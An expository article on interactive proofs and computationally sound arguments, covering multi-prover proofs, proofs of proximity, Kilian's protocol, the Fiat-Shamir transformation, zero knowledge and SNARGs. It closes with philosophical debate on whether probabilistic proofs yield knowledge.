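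The prover can first send a commitment, a short message that fixes the whole proof before the verifier asks anything. This restores the soundness guarantee against provers with limited computing power. Using several provers that can't communicate with each other can restore it even against provers with unlimited computing power.

### Provers who cannot talk to each other

A verifier can check a PCP by questioning two provers that cannot communicate, such as two bank cards in a machine that blocks signals between them. The verifier asks the first prover for all q bits it wants to read, and asks the second for just one of those bits, chosen at random. It accepts if the q bits pass the PCP's own check and the two provers agree on the shared bit.

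The second prover does not know which other bits the verifier has asked for, so its answer depends only on the one position it sees, and its answers to all possible questions form a fixed table. If the claim is false, the PCP verifier would reject that table with probability at least 1/2. To avoid rejection in those cases, the first prover must give an answer that differs from the table in at least one of the q positions, and the verifier checks that position against the second prover's answer with probability at least 1/q. Each round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/(2q). For q = 10 this is 5%, and the provers' chance of escaping detection for 200 rounds is below 1 in 28,000.

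MIP is the class of claims that several provers who cannot communicate with each other can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, so these provers can prove claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. The verifier can name any position in such a proof with a polynomial number of bits. A single prover can prove only the claims in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is smaller than NEXP.

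The theorem assumes that the provers are isolated, and the verifier has to ensure this by other means. The verifier can itself break the isolation if its question to one prover depends on what the other has just answered, because the question then passes information between them. Crépeau and Yang call this problem contamination in *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*. The thesis *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* notes that even without communicating, provers may be able to produce correlated random values, which can break protocols that rely on their answers being statistically independent.

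Provers who share entangled quantum particles can correlate their answers in ways that are otherwise impossible. Ito and Vidick showed in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012) that a verifier can still check every claim in NEXP with the help of such provers. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that MIP\*, the class of claims provable this way, equals RE, which includes every true claim that a given computer program eventually halts.

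### When the input is too long to read

The verifiers described so far read only a little of the proof but all of the claim, which may be too much to read if the claim concerns a huge database. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier reads a few entries of the input and questions a prover who knows all of it. Such a verifier cannot reliably detect a single wrong entry, so soundness covers only inputs that are ε-far from every valid one, meaning that more than a fraction ε of their entries would have to change to make them valid.

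For example, a table assigns one of a million lockers to each of a million pupils, and the prover claims that no two pupils share a locker. The verifier names a random locker, the prover names its owner, and the verifier looks up that pupil's entry. Suppose 10,000 lockers have two owners each, which leaves 10,000 others with none. The prover cannot name an owner for a locker that has none, so each round has a 1% chance of exposing the false claim, and 500 rounds have a 99.3% chance. A verifier who read 500 random entries without a prover would have only about a 0.25% chance of finding two pupils with the same locker. If only one locker had two owners, the false claim would almost certainly go undetected with either method.

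In this protocol, the prover's answers determine which entries the verifier reads. Goldreich, Rothblum and Skverer asked in 2023 what a verifier can still do if it must keep its conversation with the prover separate from its reading of the input. One part of the verifier talks to the prover, another reads the input, and neither learns anything from the other. A third part sees both records and decides. The first two parts use the same coin tosses in the pre-coordinated model and toss separate coins in the isolated model. In *On the Power of Computationally Sound Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (ITCS 2026), Strauss settled what both models can do when soundness has to hold only against provers with limited computing power.

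With shared coins, the separation costs almost nothing. The result assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Strauss converts any public-coin proof of this kind as follows:

1. The prover commits to a string that is supposed to equal the input.
2. The two parties carry out the original conversation.
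3. The verifier asks for the entries that it would have read in the input, and the prover reveals them from the committed string.
4. The verifier compares the committed string with the real input at a number of random places proportional to 1/ε.

Suppose that ε is 1% and that the input differs from every valid input in more than 1% of places. If the committed string differs from the input in at most 0.5% of places, it is more than 0.5% away from every valid input, and the original check exposes it with high probability. If it differs in more, the chance that 1,000 random comparisons all miss the difference is below 0.7%. The order of the steps matters because the prover learns from the questions in step 3 which entries matter to the verifier. The communication grows by roughly the number of entries the original verifier read, times a factor that depends on the strength of the hash function.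 By contrast, Goldreich, Rothblum and Skverer had shown that under statistical soundness, public-coin proofs in this model with a fixed number of rounds can do little more than a test without a prover.

In the isolated model, the prover is nearly useless even if its computing power is limited. Strauss proved that if such a proof uses q reads and c bits of conversation, a tester without any prover can do the same job with O(cq) reads. The part of the verifier that reads the input does not depend on the conversation, so the tester can run it about c times and use the same readings to estimate the verifier's chance of accepting for each of the at most 2ᶜ possible conversations. For each valid input, the tester then calculates whether an honest prover with that input would have convinced the verifier, and it accepts if at least one would have. These calculations may take exponential time but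 require no further reads. Strauss's conversion avoids this limit only because both parts of the verifier know the random places in step 4, so one can read the real entry while the other asks the prover for the committed one.

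## Arguments that hold only against provers with limited computing power

The commitment that keeps a prover from rewriting a PCP works only if the prover cannot solve a certain hard computational problem. Cryptographers use the term "argument" for a protocol whose soundness depends on such a limit. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) used it to distinguish these protocols from statistically sound interactive proofs, and strongly objected to colleagues who said "pseudo-proof" instead.

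### What computational soundness requires

Chaum, and independently Brassard and Crépeau, had studied such protocols in the mid-1980s, and Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988), in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, unified their approaches. Damgård and Pfitzmann (1997), in *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, later spelled out the definition. An argument for a set L of true claims has soundness error ε if, for every prover strategy P\* that runs in polynomial time,

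Pr[⟨P\*, V⟩(x) = 1] ≤ ε(x) for all but finitely many x ∉ L.

Unlike statistical soundness, this definition allows finitely many exceptions, because a program can contain ready-made forgeries for a few claims. In the strictest version, the strategy also receives advice for each claim length. The advice must have polynomial length, but preparing it may have taken any amount of computation.

Completeness changes too, because the honest prover must now run in polynomial time and may be unable to find a proof of the claim by itself. It therefore receives one as an extra input, called a witness, such as an assignment that satisfies the formula in question.

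Messages that would convince the verifier of a false claim may well exist under the definition in *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000), which requires only that nobody can feasibly find them. Micali imagines a walker on a beach who finds a pattern in the sand that spells out a valid proof of some statement. Wind and waves have had a few billion years to produce it, but if finding a proof of a false statement would take far longer than that, the walker still has good reason to believe the statement in the sand.

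Arguments give a weaker guarantee than proofs, but they can be much shorter than the witness and can cover more claims. Interactive proofs with a single prover can prove only claims in PSPACE, while Micali's arguments can establish the result of any exponential-time computation, a class that most theorists believe is larger. Micali calls it a paradox that the weaker prover seems able to prove more, and resolves it by pointing out that a prover with limited power is also less able to deceive.

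### Committing to a long proof with a short message

Brassard and colleagues illustrate commitment with a bit that the prover writes on the floor and covers with opaque tape. The verifier cannot see the bit, and the prover can no longer change it. To commit to a proof of many billions of bits, the prover usually uses a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented. The tree is built with a hash function h that turns, say, 512 bits into 256. This function must be collision-resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find a collision (two different inputs with the same output).

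A prover can commit to a string of eight 256-bit blocks, v₀ to v₇, by hashing the blocks in pairs, hashing the four results in pairs, and hashing the last two values into one. This final value, the root, is the commitment. To open v₃, the prover sends v₃ together with v₂, h(v₀, v₁) and the value for the right half of the tree. The verifier computes h(v₂, v₃), hashes h(v₀, v₁) together with the result, hashes that together with the value for the right half, and checks that the outcome equals the root. Doubling the number of blocks adds only one value to the three sent with the opened block, so a tree with 2³² blocks requires 32.

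If the prover could open v₃ as two different blocks, the verifier's two calculations would start from different values and end at the same root. At some step, two different inputs to h would therefore give the same output, and the prover's messages would contain this collision.

### Kilian's protocol

In 1992 Joe Kilian combined the hash tree with a PCP. Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian’s Protocol*, describe the result as the first succinct argument, meaning that its messages are much shorter than the witness. It works as follows:

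1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends its description.
2. The prover turns its witness into a PCP, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins that the PCP verifier needs and sends the results.
4. The prover works out which positions these coins select and opens them.
5. The verifier checks each opening against the root, then runs the PCP's own check on the opened bits.

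A PCP of 2⁴⁰ bits fills about 137 gigabytes. With 256-bit blocks, opening one position takes 1,056 bytes for the block and 32 hash values. The reader in Arora's example examined 300 bits to reduce the error to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and opening 300 positions takes about 317 kilobytes. The prover saves no work because it still has to write out the whole PCP.

Choosing the hash function at random in step 1 matters because, for any fixed function, there is a short program that prints a collision at once. The program only needs to contain the collision, so it exists even if no one knows how to write it. No short program can contain collisions for every function in a large family.

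### Turning a cheat into a collision

Cryptographers prove that such a protocol is sound by a reduction: they show how to use any successful cheat to solve the problem that they assume to be hard. Suppose that a program P\* persuades Kilian's verifier of a false claim with a probability clearly above the soundness error of the PCP. The following procedure uses P\* to find a collision:

1. Give P\* a hash function, wait until it sends a root, and save a copy of its complete state.
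2. Send it random coins, and write down every bit that it opens correctly.
3. Restore the saved state, send fresh coins and write down the newly opened bits. Repeat this many times.
4. As soon as P\* opens one position as 0 in one run and as 1 in another, read off the collision from the two openings.

Such a conflict must occur. Otherwise, the collected bits would form a single string that P\* had fixed before seeing any coins. The PCP verifier would accept this string about as often as P\* succeeds, which for a false claim is more often than the soundness of the PCP allows. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, but the security proof can, because P\* is a program that can be restarted from a saved state.

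Kilian gave only an informal version of this argument. Chiesa and colleagues proved the tightest bound so far. For a cheat that runs for t steps, a PCP of ℓ bits and any margin δ > 0,

soundness error ≤ ε_PCP + ε_hash + δ,

where ε_PCP is the soundness error of the PCP and ε_hash is the largest probability with which a program can open one position in two ways after about (ℓ/δ)·t steps. The factor ℓ/δ is the price of rewinding, because each run reveals only a few bits and the procedure has to collect nearly all of them.

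This loss can be large. Suppose the PCP has 2⁴⁰ bits, the cheating prover can run 2⁸⁰ steps, and the 256-bit hash function has no weaknesses. Ignoring constant factors, the rewinding proof limits the hash function's contribution only to about 2⁻⁵, or 3%, even with the best choice of δ. A 512-bit function reduces this bound to about 2⁻⁹¹. No known attack on the 256-bit version comes near 3%, and a different proof, which treats the hash function as perfectly random, gives a bound of about 2⁻⁹⁶ for it.

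### Why the conclusion is conditional

The reduction proves that if nobody can feasibly find collisions, then nobody can feasibly cheat. Collisions exist, since there are 2⁵¹² possible inputs and only 2²⁵⁶ outputs. Nobody has proved that they are hard to find, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some claims in NP cannot be decided in polynomial time. The evidence for collision resistance is that many capable people have looked for collisions in the functions now in use and have not found any.

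How long an assumption has to hold depends on what it protects. Stored encrypted messages are at risk from any attack discovered later. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for faster adoption of newer encryption after private warnings from AI companies. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's claim that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that officials see no immediate threat, although researchers expect attacks to improve. An interactive argument is less exposed, because a cheating prover must break the assumption while the protocol is running. Brassard and Crépeau remark that an algorithm that needed months on a supercomputer would not really matter for such a protocol.

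### Zero knowledge and knowledge soundness

Brassard and colleagues wanted to convince a verifier without revealing the witness. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. Formally, every polynomial-time verifier must have a simulator, a polynomial-time program that produces conversations that look just like real ones without ever contacting the prover. The verifier could therefore have produced everything it sees by itself. Zero knowledge is perfect if the simulated and real conversations have the same probability distribution, and computational if no polynomial-time test can tell them apart.

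In Brassard and colleagues' protocol, the prover knows an input that makes a circuit of logic gates output "true". One round goes like this:

1. The prover scrambles the truth table of every gate. It shuffles the rows, and for each wire in the circuit it tosses a coin to decide whether to flip all the values on that wire. It then commits to every entry separately.
2. The verifier picks challenge A or challenge B at random.
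3. On A, the prover opens all the entries and reveals the flips, and the verifier checks that the tables are genuine. On B, the prover opens only the row in each table that its secret input uses, and the verifier checks that the rows fit together and that the final output is "true".

Unless it can break the commitments, a prover that does not know a suitable input can prepare for either challenge but not both, so it passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. An honest prover reveals nothing, because the answer to challenge A shows only a random scrambling and the answer to challenge B shows only random bits. The simulator guesses the challenge, prepares the matching answer and restarts the round if the guess is wrong.

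With suitable commitments, this protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge for every claim in NP. Statistically sound proofs probably cannot achieve that, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, by a theorem that Brassard and Crépeau cite. A designer therefore has to choose whether the prover or the verifier gets the stronger protection. In the computationally zero-knowledge proofs of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, the prover can never break soundness, but a verifier who keeps the transcript can spend years trying to extract the secret.

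Soundness alone guarantees little when a claim is always true. Every composite number has factors, for example, so the interesting claim is that the prover knows them. Knowledge soundness covers such claims by requiring an extractor, a program that can restart the prover from earlier states and recovers a witness (here, the factors) from any prover that succeeds often enough. In Damgård and Pfitzmann's definition, a protocol has knowledge error κ if the extractor works on every prover whose success probability p is greater than κ. The extractor's expected number of steps must be at most nᶜ/(p − κ), where n is the length of the claim and c is a constant. Extraction may therefore take a long time when p is barely above κ.

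In the circuit protocol, after the prover commits, the extractor requests A, rewinds the prover to that point, and requests B. The answer to A reveals the flips and the answer to B reveals the flipped values, which together give the secret input. For Kilian's protocol, the extractor of Chiesa and colleagues gathers the PCP bit by bit, as in the soundness proof, and then decodes the witness from it.

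### Removing the conversation

An interactive argument convinces only the verifier who chose the coins. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had found a way around this when they turned an identification protocol into a digital signature scheme. In the Fiat-Shamir transformation, the prover computes the verifier's random message itself, by applying a hash function to what it has sent so far. Micali used a similar step to make Kilian's protocol non-interactive. The claim is that a program M, given an input x, outputs y after exactly t steps:

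1. The prover runs M on x and records every step.
2. It turns the record into a PCP, builds a hash tree over it and obtains the root R.
3. It hashes the claim together with R, and uses the output as the PCP verifier's coins.
4. It publishes R and the openings of the positions that these coins select.

Anyone can repeat step 3 and check the openings. The prover cannot choose the coins first and then write a PCP to suit them, because any change to the PCP changes R and therefore the coins. The time to check the proof grows only as a power of log t. The verifier could handle a proof about a computation of even 2¹⁰⁰ steps, though no prover could carry out that computation.

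Micali proved this system sound in the random oracle model. In this model, all parties can query an oracle that answers each new query with a random string and gives the same answer to repeated queries. A party can learn an answer only by querying the oracle. For a security parameter k and certain constants a and b, a cheating prover who makes at most 2ᵃᵏ queries obtains an accepted proof of a given false claim with probability at most 2⁻ᵇᵏ. The theorem needs no hardness assumption and limits only the number of queries, not the prover's computing time.

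The model also simplifies the analysis. Whoever runs the oracle sees every block that the prover hashes, so an extractor can reconstruct the PCP from the prover's queries without rewinding. This is why the bound of 2⁻⁹⁶ above was much better than the one from the rewinding proof.

In practice, people replace the oracle with an ordinary hash function. Micali's theorem does not apply to such a function, because it is a short public program whose outputs are not random. Micali conjectured that a suitable hash function can take the oracle's place. For some protocols, deliberately designed to make the replacement fail, it fails with every hash function.

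### Why a non-interactive proof needs a smaller error

With a live verifier, a cheating prover must start a new conversation for each attempt. If the soundness error is 2⁻⁴⁰, it needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts. At one per second, these would take some 35,000 years, and the verifier would refuse further attempts long before then.

After the Fiat-Shamir transformation, a cheating prover can make many attempts in private and publish only one that passes. It writes a false PCP, computes the root and the coins, and sees which positions the coins select. If the check would fail, it changes one block and tries again with the new root. In the tree with 2³² blocks, each new attempt needs only 32 hashes to update the root and one to compute the coins. With 2⁶⁰ attempts and an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per attempt, the prover can expect about 2²⁰, or a million, acceptable proofs of a false claim.

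The error can be lowered until even 2⁶⁰ attempts are very unlikely to succeed. With an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most 2⁻⁶⁸. At Arora's rate of three bits for each halving of the error, the prover has to open 384 positions instead of 120, and the proof grows from about 127 to 406 kilobytes.

The damage can be much worse if a protocol has many rounds. Forty rounds of the circuit protocol have a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. But if the prover computes the challenge for each round by hashing the conversation so far, a cheat can prepare for challenge A in the first round and scramble the tables again if the hash gives B. Each round takes two attempts on average, so the whole forgery takes about 80. If the prover must instead commit to all 40 rounds before it computes any challenge, the cheat needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts.

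### When repetition fails to help

Repeating an interactive proof reduces its soundness error exponentially, even if the copies run in parallel. For arguments, parallel copies can fail to help at all. Pietrzak and Wikström (2010), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, give a simple example in which the verifier holds a secret decryption key:

1. The verifier encrypts a random bit b and sends the ciphertext B.
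2. The prover sends a ciphertext C of its own.
3. If C differs from B, the verifier decrypts C and sends back the result.
4. The prover wins if it can name b.

With strong enough encryption, a polynomial-time cheating prover without the key can do little better than guess, so the error is about 1/2. When two copies run in parallel, with ciphertexts B₁ and B₂, the cheating prover can send B₂ back in the first copy and B₁ in the second. The verifier decrypts both, and the prover wins both copies. If the copies run one after the other, the first ends before B₂ arrives, and the error falls to about 1/4. A prover with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the trick, because it could decrypt B without help.

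Pietrzak and Wikström also constructed an eight-round argument in which the verifier holds no such secret. Its error is 3/4, and under their cryptographic assumptions no polynomial number of parallel copies brings it below 1/17. But they list several cases in which parallel repetition does reduce the error, including arguments with at most three rounds and arguments in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses, as in Kilian's protocol.

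Sequential repetition reduces the error of arguments in general, but in practice the reduction can be limited. Damgård and Pfitzmann point out that most protocols use the same problem instance, such as one particular hash function, in every round. Breaking that instance once is then enough to cheat in all the rounds. If somebody can break it with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, the error stays at 2⁻⁶⁰ or more, however many rounds there are.

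### Short proofs without a random oracle

A succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, is a single message that is much shorter than the witness and quick to check. A SNARK is a SNARG with knowledge soundness, and a zk-SNARK is also zero-knowledge. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a zk-SNARK for showing that a response came from the model a provider had committed to. Without a random oracle, a SNARG needs a common reference string, which a trusted party generates at random and publishes in advance. Otherwise, a cheating program could have an accepted proof of a false claim built in.

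Cryptographers would like to prove SNARGs sound from the hardness of some well-studied problem, as they can for Kilian's protocol. The usual method is a black-box reduction, which uses a cheating prover only through its inputs and outputs. In *Separating succinct non-interactive arguments from all falsifiable assumptions*, Gentry and Wichs (2011) proved that no such reduction can base the soundness of a SNARG for all of NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless that assumption is false. An assumption is falsifiable if anyone who can break it can demonstrate this in an efficient test. For example, someone who can factor efficiently can show it by factoring numbers that a challenger picks. Nearly all standard assumptions are falsifiable.

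Their argument starts from an imaginary cheat with unlimited computing power, which picks random false claims and finds short accepted proofs for them. If a reduction existed, it could use this cheat to break the assumption. But for suitable kinds of claim, no efficient program can tell random false claims from random true ones, and because the proofs are so short, the cheat can choose them so that they do not help distinguish the two. One can therefore replace the cheat with an ordinary program that picks true claims together with their witnesses and proves them honestly. The reduction cannot distinguish this program from the cheat, so it still breaks the assumption. The whole attack now runs in polynomial time, which means the assumption was false.

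One way around the barrier is to accept an assumption that nobody can test. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) builds SNARKs from hash functions assumed to be "extractable", which means that whoever produces a valid output must know an input that leads to it. To refute this assumption, a program would have to produce a valid output and show that it does not know such an input, and there is no efficient test for that.

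Another way around the 2011 barrier is to require only non-adaptive soundness, where a cheating prover must choose the false claim before seeing the reference string. Chen and Jin (2026) explain in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* that the barrier applies to adaptive soundness, where the prover may choose the claim after seeing the string. They also show that part of the barrier remains for non-adaptive soundness if the reference string is much shorter than the witness, at least for reductions that query the cheating prover only a limited number of times. Every known SNARG based on ordinary polynomial-time hardness of standard assumptions has a reduction that queries the prover just once.

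Researchers have made more progress with longer reference strings. Much of it relies on the assumed difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Researchers have built SNARGs from LWE for all deterministic computations and for large batches of NP claims. *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) extends this to every set of claims in NP where each false claim has a reasonably short logical refutation. The refutation must exist, but neither the prover nor the verifier needs to know it. If NP differs from coNP, as most researchers believe, some sets in NP have false claims without short refutations.

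Two papers from 2026 cover all of NP, each with an unusual additional assumption. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) relies on LWE and on a conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers rather than about computational hardness. Its soundness proof also uses the internal workings of the cheating program instead of treating it as a black box, so Gentry and Wichs's theorem does not apply.

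*SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a variant of Jin and colleagues' construction may already work for all of NP. The variant is sound for every false claim that has a short refutation, so a successful forgery would be evidence that the claim has no short refutation. Nobody knows how to certify that without searching through all the possible refutations. Hsieh and colleagues assume that no shortcut is provably correct in a certain weak system of arithmetic. They also need LWE, a second standard cryptographic assumption, and the assumption that efficient algorithms can do without randomness. If their new assumption is false, a problem that Alexander Razborov posed in 2015 would have a surprisingly simple answer, one that Hsieh and colleagues think "might be too good to be true".

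## Whether an accepted proof amounts to knowledge

A soundness theorem limits how often a verifier accepts false claims, but people usually want to know whether one particular claim is true. To conclude this from the fact that the verifier accepted, they have to rely on five premises:

1. The soundness theorem is correct.
2. The hardness assumption behind it holds, if it needs one.
3. The formal statement says what people think it says.
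4. The verifier ran as specified.
5. The formal statement supports the claim about the world that people care about.

A published soundness theorem could be wrong, although a computer-checked proof like the one for sum-check makes that very unlikely. Arguments, unlike statistically sound proofs, also need a hardness assumption.

A formal statement can easily differ from what its author meant. Suppose a website must check that a customer is at least 18, and a programmer writes this as "the age minus 18 is one of the numbers from 0 to 96", in arithmetic modulo 97. A 17-year-old passes, because 17 − 18 equals 96 modulo 97. Everybody else passes too, because 0 to 96 are the only numbers in this arithmetic.

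The verifier must run the right program on working hardware, and in some protocols it must also keep its coin flips secret. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that the graph protocol therefore relies on the physical assumption that Merlin cannot look into Arthur's study and see which graph Arthur has picked.

The step from the formal statement to the world can fail even if everything else is in order. A zk-SNARK, for instance, can show that a response came from the model a provider had committed to, which rules out that the provider used a cheaper model or edited the response. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that the model gave this answer, even though the capital is Canberra. The proof contains no evidence about how reliable the model is on such questions, so it doesn't show whether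 the answer is true.

The soundness error doesn't account for any of these possible failures. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe the same problem in assessments of catastrophic risks. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. This rate of flaws is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

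### How likely an accepted claim is to be false

Even if all five premises hold, the soundness error is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. It limits the probability that the verifier accepts a claim, given that the claim is false. To get from one to the other, one needs to know how common false claims are. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before the verifier has checked it, and ε the probability that a false claim gets through. If the verifier always accepts true claims, Bayes' theorem gives

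Pr[false | accepted] = (1 − p)ε / (p + (1 − p)ε).

Suppose 1% of the claims that reach the verifier are true and ε is 2⁻²⁰. Out of 100 million claims, the verifier accepts the one million true ones and about 94 of the 99 million false ones, so an accepted claim has about a 0.01% chance of being false. If only one claim in a million were true, that chance would be almost 49%.

If 1% of claims are true, as before, but there is also a 0.1% chance that a cheat has found a flaw in the verifier that lets any false claim through, ε rises to about 0.001. The chance that an accepted claim is false rises to about 9%, and stays there even if more rounds reduce the soundness error to 2⁻¹²⁸. This figure is an average over two situations. If no cheat has found a flaw, hardly any accepted claims are false, but if one has and uses it for every false claim, 99% are. An operator might notice the verifier suddenly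 accepting nearly everything, but a careful cheat would use the flaw sparingly.

Running the same verifier again does not help against such a flaw. *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics*, a mailing-list post, points out that running a proof-checking program a second time almost eliminates random errors, such as those from electrical fluctuations, but repeats systematic ones. A second verifier, written by a different team, can help. If it also has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that the cheat has found, and the two chances are independent, the probability that both verifiers fail is one in a million. The chance that a claim accepted by both is false then drops back to about 0.01%. But the flaws are not independent if both teams worked from the same faulty specification.

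### Why mathematicians reject randomized tests

Philosophers have mostly discussed probabilistic evidence in mathematics through a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. To test a number n, it picks smaller numbers at random and checks each for a property that is quick to compute. If n is prime, no smaller number has the property. If n is composite, more than three-quarters of them do, and any one of these is a "witness" that n is composite. A composite number therefore passes k rounds with probability below 4⁻ᵏ, so it passes ten rounds with probability below 2⁻²⁰.

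To bring the chance that n is composite below one in a billion, someone who starts at even odds needs 15 rounds, and a sceptic who gave n only a 1% chance of being prime needs just 19. The computer scientist David Harel wrote that very probably correct answers are fine for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but mathematicians will not list a number among the largest known primes without a deductive proof.

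Don Fallis asked in a 1997 article whether there is any good epistemic reason for this policy, meaning one to do with gaining knowledge or avoiding error. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he goes through the candidates and finds none satisfactory. Reliability is the obvious one, but people and computers also make mistakes in deductive proofs, especially in long ones. Proving that a 20-digit number is prime by trial division can take up to 10¹⁰ divisions. If each division has a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 1%. Twenty rounds of Rabin's test take fewer than 3,000 multiplications. At the same error rate, the total chance of an error or an unlucky draw is about 3 in a billion.

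Readers can find a mistake in a deductive proof by rechecking it, but Fallis notes that mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of the four-colour theorem, whereas anyone who doubts the result of Rabin's test can simply draw more numbers. Understanding doesn't explain the preference for deductive proof either, because mathematicians accept trial division, which provides very little of it. They might especially dislike being wrong through bad luck rather than through their own fault, but it is unclear why they should accept a higher total risk of error to avoid that. Berry, in *Should Mathematicians Play Dice?*, defends the policy of requiring deductive proof while allowing that randomized methods may be more reliable in practice.

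### Lottery tickets and witnesses

Most philosophers think you do not know that your lottery ticket will lose if your only evidence is the odds, however many tickets there are. If passing Rabin's test is evidence of the same kind, it does not give knowledge either.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, sees an important difference between the evidence that a lottery ticket will lose and the evidence from Rabin's primality test. You would know that the lottery is fair and has a million tickets whether your ticket was going to win or lose. The result of Rabin's test, however, depends on whether the number is prime, since a prime always passes and a composite hardly ever does. This dependence makes the result better evidence than odds alone, although Easwaran does not say whether it is enough for knowledge.

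In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami argues that passing ten rounds of the test does not let you know that n is prime. If it did, you could deduce that no smaller number is a witness, because a prime has no witnesses. Hamami compares this to an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three-quarters are black. You draw ten balls, putting each one back, and all of them are white. The chance of this with mostly black balls is less than one in a million. Anyone who still denies that you know the next ball will not be black must also deny that you know n is prime, because from that knowledge you could deduce that the next number tested will not be a witness. According to Hamami, you know only that n is very probably prime.

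The verifier in an interactive proof can make the same deduction. If it knew that the claim was true, it could infer that this run was not one of the rare ones in which a cheating prover succeeds by luck, although it has no separate evidence about that. This argument gives no reason to distrust the result, though. Hamami explicitly leaves open whether a probabilistic proof can justify belief or make it rational to accept the claim. Most practical decisions depend on that question, and for them the probability that the claim is false is more useful than deciding whether the verifier "knows" it.

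### What someone else can learn from the record

Easwaran attributes the mathematicians' policy to the needs of their community. A deductive proof is transferable, meaning that an expert who considers each step can become convinced without trusting the author. In Easwaran's words, "the sequence of propositions itself constitutes the proof". A list of 100 numbers that are not witnesses lacks this property. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may not be witnesses, so a dishonest author could pick 100 of those and claim to have chosen them at random. Fixing the list in advance, say by using the digits of π, would not fully solve the problem, because the author might be free to choose a composite n that passes with that list.

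The difficulty had already come up in an online discussion. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis (1998) credits Randy Pollack with observing that the record of a test does not show whether its numbers were random. Fallis replied that readers of other scientific journals also cannot rule out faked data from the published paper alone, yet those sciences reach consensus. Easwaran accepts that experiments need only be reproducible and leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on more.

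Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, thinks that the definition is unfair to randomized tests, because readers of ordinary proofs also have to do some work themselves. To check that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. Similarly, a reader who learns that a number passes Rabin's test can run the test with fresh random numbers. The numbers the author drew are a historical detail, like the author having first proved a lemma in another way.

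Jackson's reply works for a test that anyone can run alone, but readers of an interactive proof cannot repeat the exchange unless the prover is still willing to answer. They have only the transcript, and in a zero-knowledge protocol it is worthless to them unless they trust the verifier. In the graph protocol, anyone can write down shuffled graphs with the correct answers, and *The Zero-Knowledge Property*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that these forgeries have exactly the same distribution as real transcripts. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 1% chance of being true and thinks there is a 10% chance that the supposed verifier would help fake a transcript for a false claim. After reading a perfect transcript, the reader should still give the claim about a 91% chance of being false.

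The transcript does not record the order in which the two parties made their choices, as a story in *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science* (Bledin 2007) illustrates. A cat wants to convince a mouse that a path joins the north and south gates of a maze, without showing it the path. In each round, the cat picks a spot and drops the mouse there, the mouse names a gate at random, and the cat has to lead it to that gate. If there is no such path, the cat can reach at most one of the gates from any spot and fails at least half the time. Afterwards the mouse remembers a collection of walks between gates and spots in the maze. It could have collected the same kind of walks alone, by wandering in from a random gate and back out, but those would not have convinced it of anything. The mouse is convinced because it named the gate after the cat had chosen the spot.

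Whether such an exchange counts as a proof is partly a matter of definition. Two notions of proof are familiar, an explanation that convinces mathematicians and a sequence of formal deductions. Aaronson proposes adding a third, any process that can end in a certain way if and only if the statement is true. The graph protocol meets this condition only up to its soundness error. The published version of Bledin's article, *Challenging epistemology* (2008), concludes that interactive zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs and that their supposed lessons for the theory of mathematical knowledge are either old or misleading.

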